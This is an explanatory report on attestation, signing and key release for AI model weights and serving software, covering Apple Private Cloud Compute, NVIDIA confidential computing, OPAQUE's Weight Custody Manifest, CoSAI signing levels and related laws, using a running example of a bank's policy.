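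Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a more open arrangement for the service that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promised to record the measurements of all the service's code in a public, append-only log and to publish the software images. The phone encrypts each request so that only machines whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. If Apple used a secret build, it would either fail the phone's check or leave a permanent public record.

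The log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected a build before it receives data. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its image, or less if an update comes out sooner. A harmful build logged on 1 March could therefore handle requests until 30 May before outsiders could examine it. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to work out much of the behaviour from the finished programs. It offers them a simulated server that runs on a Mac and pays rewards for important findings. This arrangement is much better than a private list, but it still depends on researchers inspecting the builds.

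In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new safeguard for the hardware, an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. If phones or auditors check attestation reports against that ledger, a key stolen from an Intel machine outside the service becomes much less useful. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

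### What a closed image can prove

Suppose a vendor gives the bank the measurement 70 but never releases the image behind it. The bank can confirm that today's machine runs the same software as yesterday's, and it can compare measurements with other customers to check that they all get the same build. Software that copies every prompt to the vendor would still pass these checks, because its measurement would be 70 on every machine. The measurement is a digest, so nobody can work out from it what the software does.

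If the bank has tested the service's answers, it can still use a matching measurement to confirm that the vendor hasn't replaced the measured software since those tests. An auditor who has read the source code under a confidentiality agreement can also sign a claim that the build with measurement 70 stores no prompts. The bank then relies on the auditor's judgement and uses attestation to confirm that the service is running the audited build. According to Kerner, Cohere plans to open its full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data, which the golden values alone cannot establish.

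### Releasing a key only to an approved machine

The bank uses evidence to decide where to send its data, and a model's owner can use the same evidence to decide where the model may run. In key release, the owner encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key only to a machine whose evidence passes verification. B's quantized model is public and doesn't need this protection, but C may want it for adapters trained on years of fraud cases.

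NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the process, which in the bank's case would work like this:

1. C encrypts the adapters and gives the key to a key broker, a service that holds keys and releases them under set conditions. E can store the encrypted files.
2. Software inside the protected virtual machine asks for the key and sends evidence from the processor and the GPU.
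3. The broker passes the evidence to a verifier, which compares it with reference values and may consult Intel's or NVIDIA's own service.
4. If the evidence passes, the broker issues a token, and the virtual machine uses the token to request the key.
5. The broker sends the key into protected memory, where the software decrypts the adapters.

A machine whose register reads 61 never gets the key, so it can't read the files. This is stronger than sending C a report and relying on somebody to act on it. But NVIDIA notes that the design doesn't protect against flaws in the approved application, and E can still shut the machine down or refuse to run it.

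In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a proposed standard for these conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the broker must hold the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise an attacker could send a manifest with valid signatures and conditions the attacker chose.

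The evidence covers a one-time challenge and a temporary public key, as in the bank's own exchange with the machine. The broker encrypts the model key with that public key, so someone who forwards another machine's evidence cannot decrypt the model key.

Permission also expires. The machine must renew it at a preset interval or stop serving the model and erase its key. Microsoft also recommends treating release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Choosing the interval involves the same trade-off as choosing any other expiry date. Siddique adds that the software needs a suitable clock, since a machine that trusted a clock under E's control might never detect that its lease had expired. He also warns that changing a program's internal status to "expired" doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory.

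The public demonstration tests much less than the full design. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement but not for a changed one. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also passes, but it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. These results show that the program applies its rules correctly to invented inputs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds, which would be better evidence if outsiders repeated it. Even then, the broker could not tell that a report had been signed with an attestation key extracted from a chip.

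### Whose interest each check serves

Siddique told Pogorelec that the manifest "protects the model from the customer", whereas earlier confidential AI did the reverse. Both kinds of protection use the same hardware, so a supplier can advertise attestation to the bank even when the checks mainly protect the supplier.

| Check | Whom it mainly serves | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | The model's owner | The customer's data, if the approved software leaks it |
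| Measurement of the serving software | The customer | The customer's choice of model, if the software can load several |
| Digest of the running model | The customer, or a regulator who approved that model | Everyone, if the approved model behaves badly |
| Signed test of the assembled system | A regulator, or a customer who did not run the test | Uses that the test did not cover |

C's broker and the bank's application should each apply their own policy to the same machine. C releases the adapter key to software that will not copy the adapters, and the bank sends transactions to software that will not copy them. Both could approve the build with measurement 70, but only after each has examined it. If C insists on closed serving software, the bank has to trust someone else's account of what happens to its data.

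None of these checks helps E much, since E cannot see inside the protected machine. NVIDIA points out that infrastructure providers also have reason to distrust their customers, whose programs may be malicious. E has to rely on isolating the virtual machine from everything else E runs.

### Three levels of maturity

Few organisations could enforce the bank's whole policy today. CoSAI sets out three levels through which they can develop their use of model signing:

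- **Basic artifact integrity.** The producer signs the model as a single unit, which ties its contents to the signer's identity. The bank can enforce its condition on signers.
- **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signed records connect a model to the models and data it came from. The bank can also check that B's copy descends from A's weights.
- **Structured attestations and policy integration.** Signed records describe how people developed a model, what properties it has and whether it complies with stated rules, in a form that software can check automatically at each stage.

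Suppliers will not all reach the same level at the same time. CoSAI says that a system designed for detailed records must still respond sensibly to a partner who offers only a basic signature. The bank could accept a basic signature for an experiment on invented data and require full lineage before the model processes real transactions. It should not quietly treat a missing record as a pass.

The levels describe records about models, so even a supplier at the top level may provide no evidence about the machine running the model. CoSAI leaves integration with confidential computing to future work. The bank's conditions on boot measurements and nonces require separate preparation, and E may be ready to meet them before C has signed anything.

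### Legal duties and official advice

Legislators have so far dealt more with protecting weights from theft and tampering than with giving customers proof of which weights are running. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, by poisoning data or pretrained components. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't prescribe signatures or hardware attestation in either case. It also exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so its high-risk requirements may not apply to the bank's assistant.

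In the US, Illinois has enacted a more specific duty. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) explains that from 1 January 2027 large frontier developers must protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This duty could apply to firm A if it is large enough, but it would not help the bank detect a change that B made after downloading the model. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the federal review of new frontier models is supposed to be voluntary, and that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

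Official advice is closer to the methods in the bank's policy. In 2024 the US National Security Agency, with British and other partners, recommended using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where AI files came from and that nobody had changed them. Under the UK government's voluntary 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security, developers should release cryptographic hashes of model components so that others can check them. The G7's minimum contents for AI bills of materials are also guidance, and an inventory that follows them does not prove what a machine has loaded.

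The bank can make this advice binding on its suppliers by contract. It could require C to sign every adapter and D to announce each new version before release. CoSAI expects regulators to demand more cryptographic proof of compliance, which a bank that already keeps signed records would find easier to provide.

### Could mandatory attestation shut out small publishers?

Such rules could also hurt people who publish or modify open models. If a law or a dominant cloud provider accepted only models from an approved list of signers, a small publisher might never get on the list. A rule that accepts only A's original digest would exclude B's honest quantized copy along with every poisoned one. Most popular open models have no publisher's signature, so even a simple signing requirement would exclude many of them today.

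The same concern arose on the web in 2023, when Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request an attestation of the visitor's browser and device. Critics objected that sites could use it to turn away unusual browsers and modified systems, and Google dropped the proposal later that year. Apple has full control of this kind over its cloud service, because its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. An outside researcher may inspect the software but can't offer iPhone users an improved version. That is reasonable for one company's private service but would be a poor rule for all open models.

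Supporters of signing can reply that it takes little effort. A small publisher can use Sigstore with an existing login and sign a new version after each change. CoSAI also leaves the policy to the consumer, so one company's refusal doesn't bind another. These replies answer the objection to signatures better than the objection to approved lists. CoSAI expects trusted signers to gain market share, and if most customers copy the same default list, everyone else loses sales even without a legal ban. Hardware attestation is harder for small operators than signing because it requires particular processors and GPUs, which someone running a model on an old computer may not have.

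It matters whether a rule applies to publishing a model or to using it for something sensitive. It is reasonable to require a bank to produce evidence before a model handles customer records, while leaving a hobbyist free to publish an unsigned adapter. If the bank wants that adapter, it can inspect the training data where possible, test the assembled system, sign the file itself and openly change its policy to name itself as the accepted signer. The work then falls to the organisation that wants to rely on the model. Regulators could support this by publishing conditions that any signer can meet, instead of a fixed list of companies. Hess reports that the federal review exempts open-weight models from US companies, so that programme, at least, does not require approval for them.
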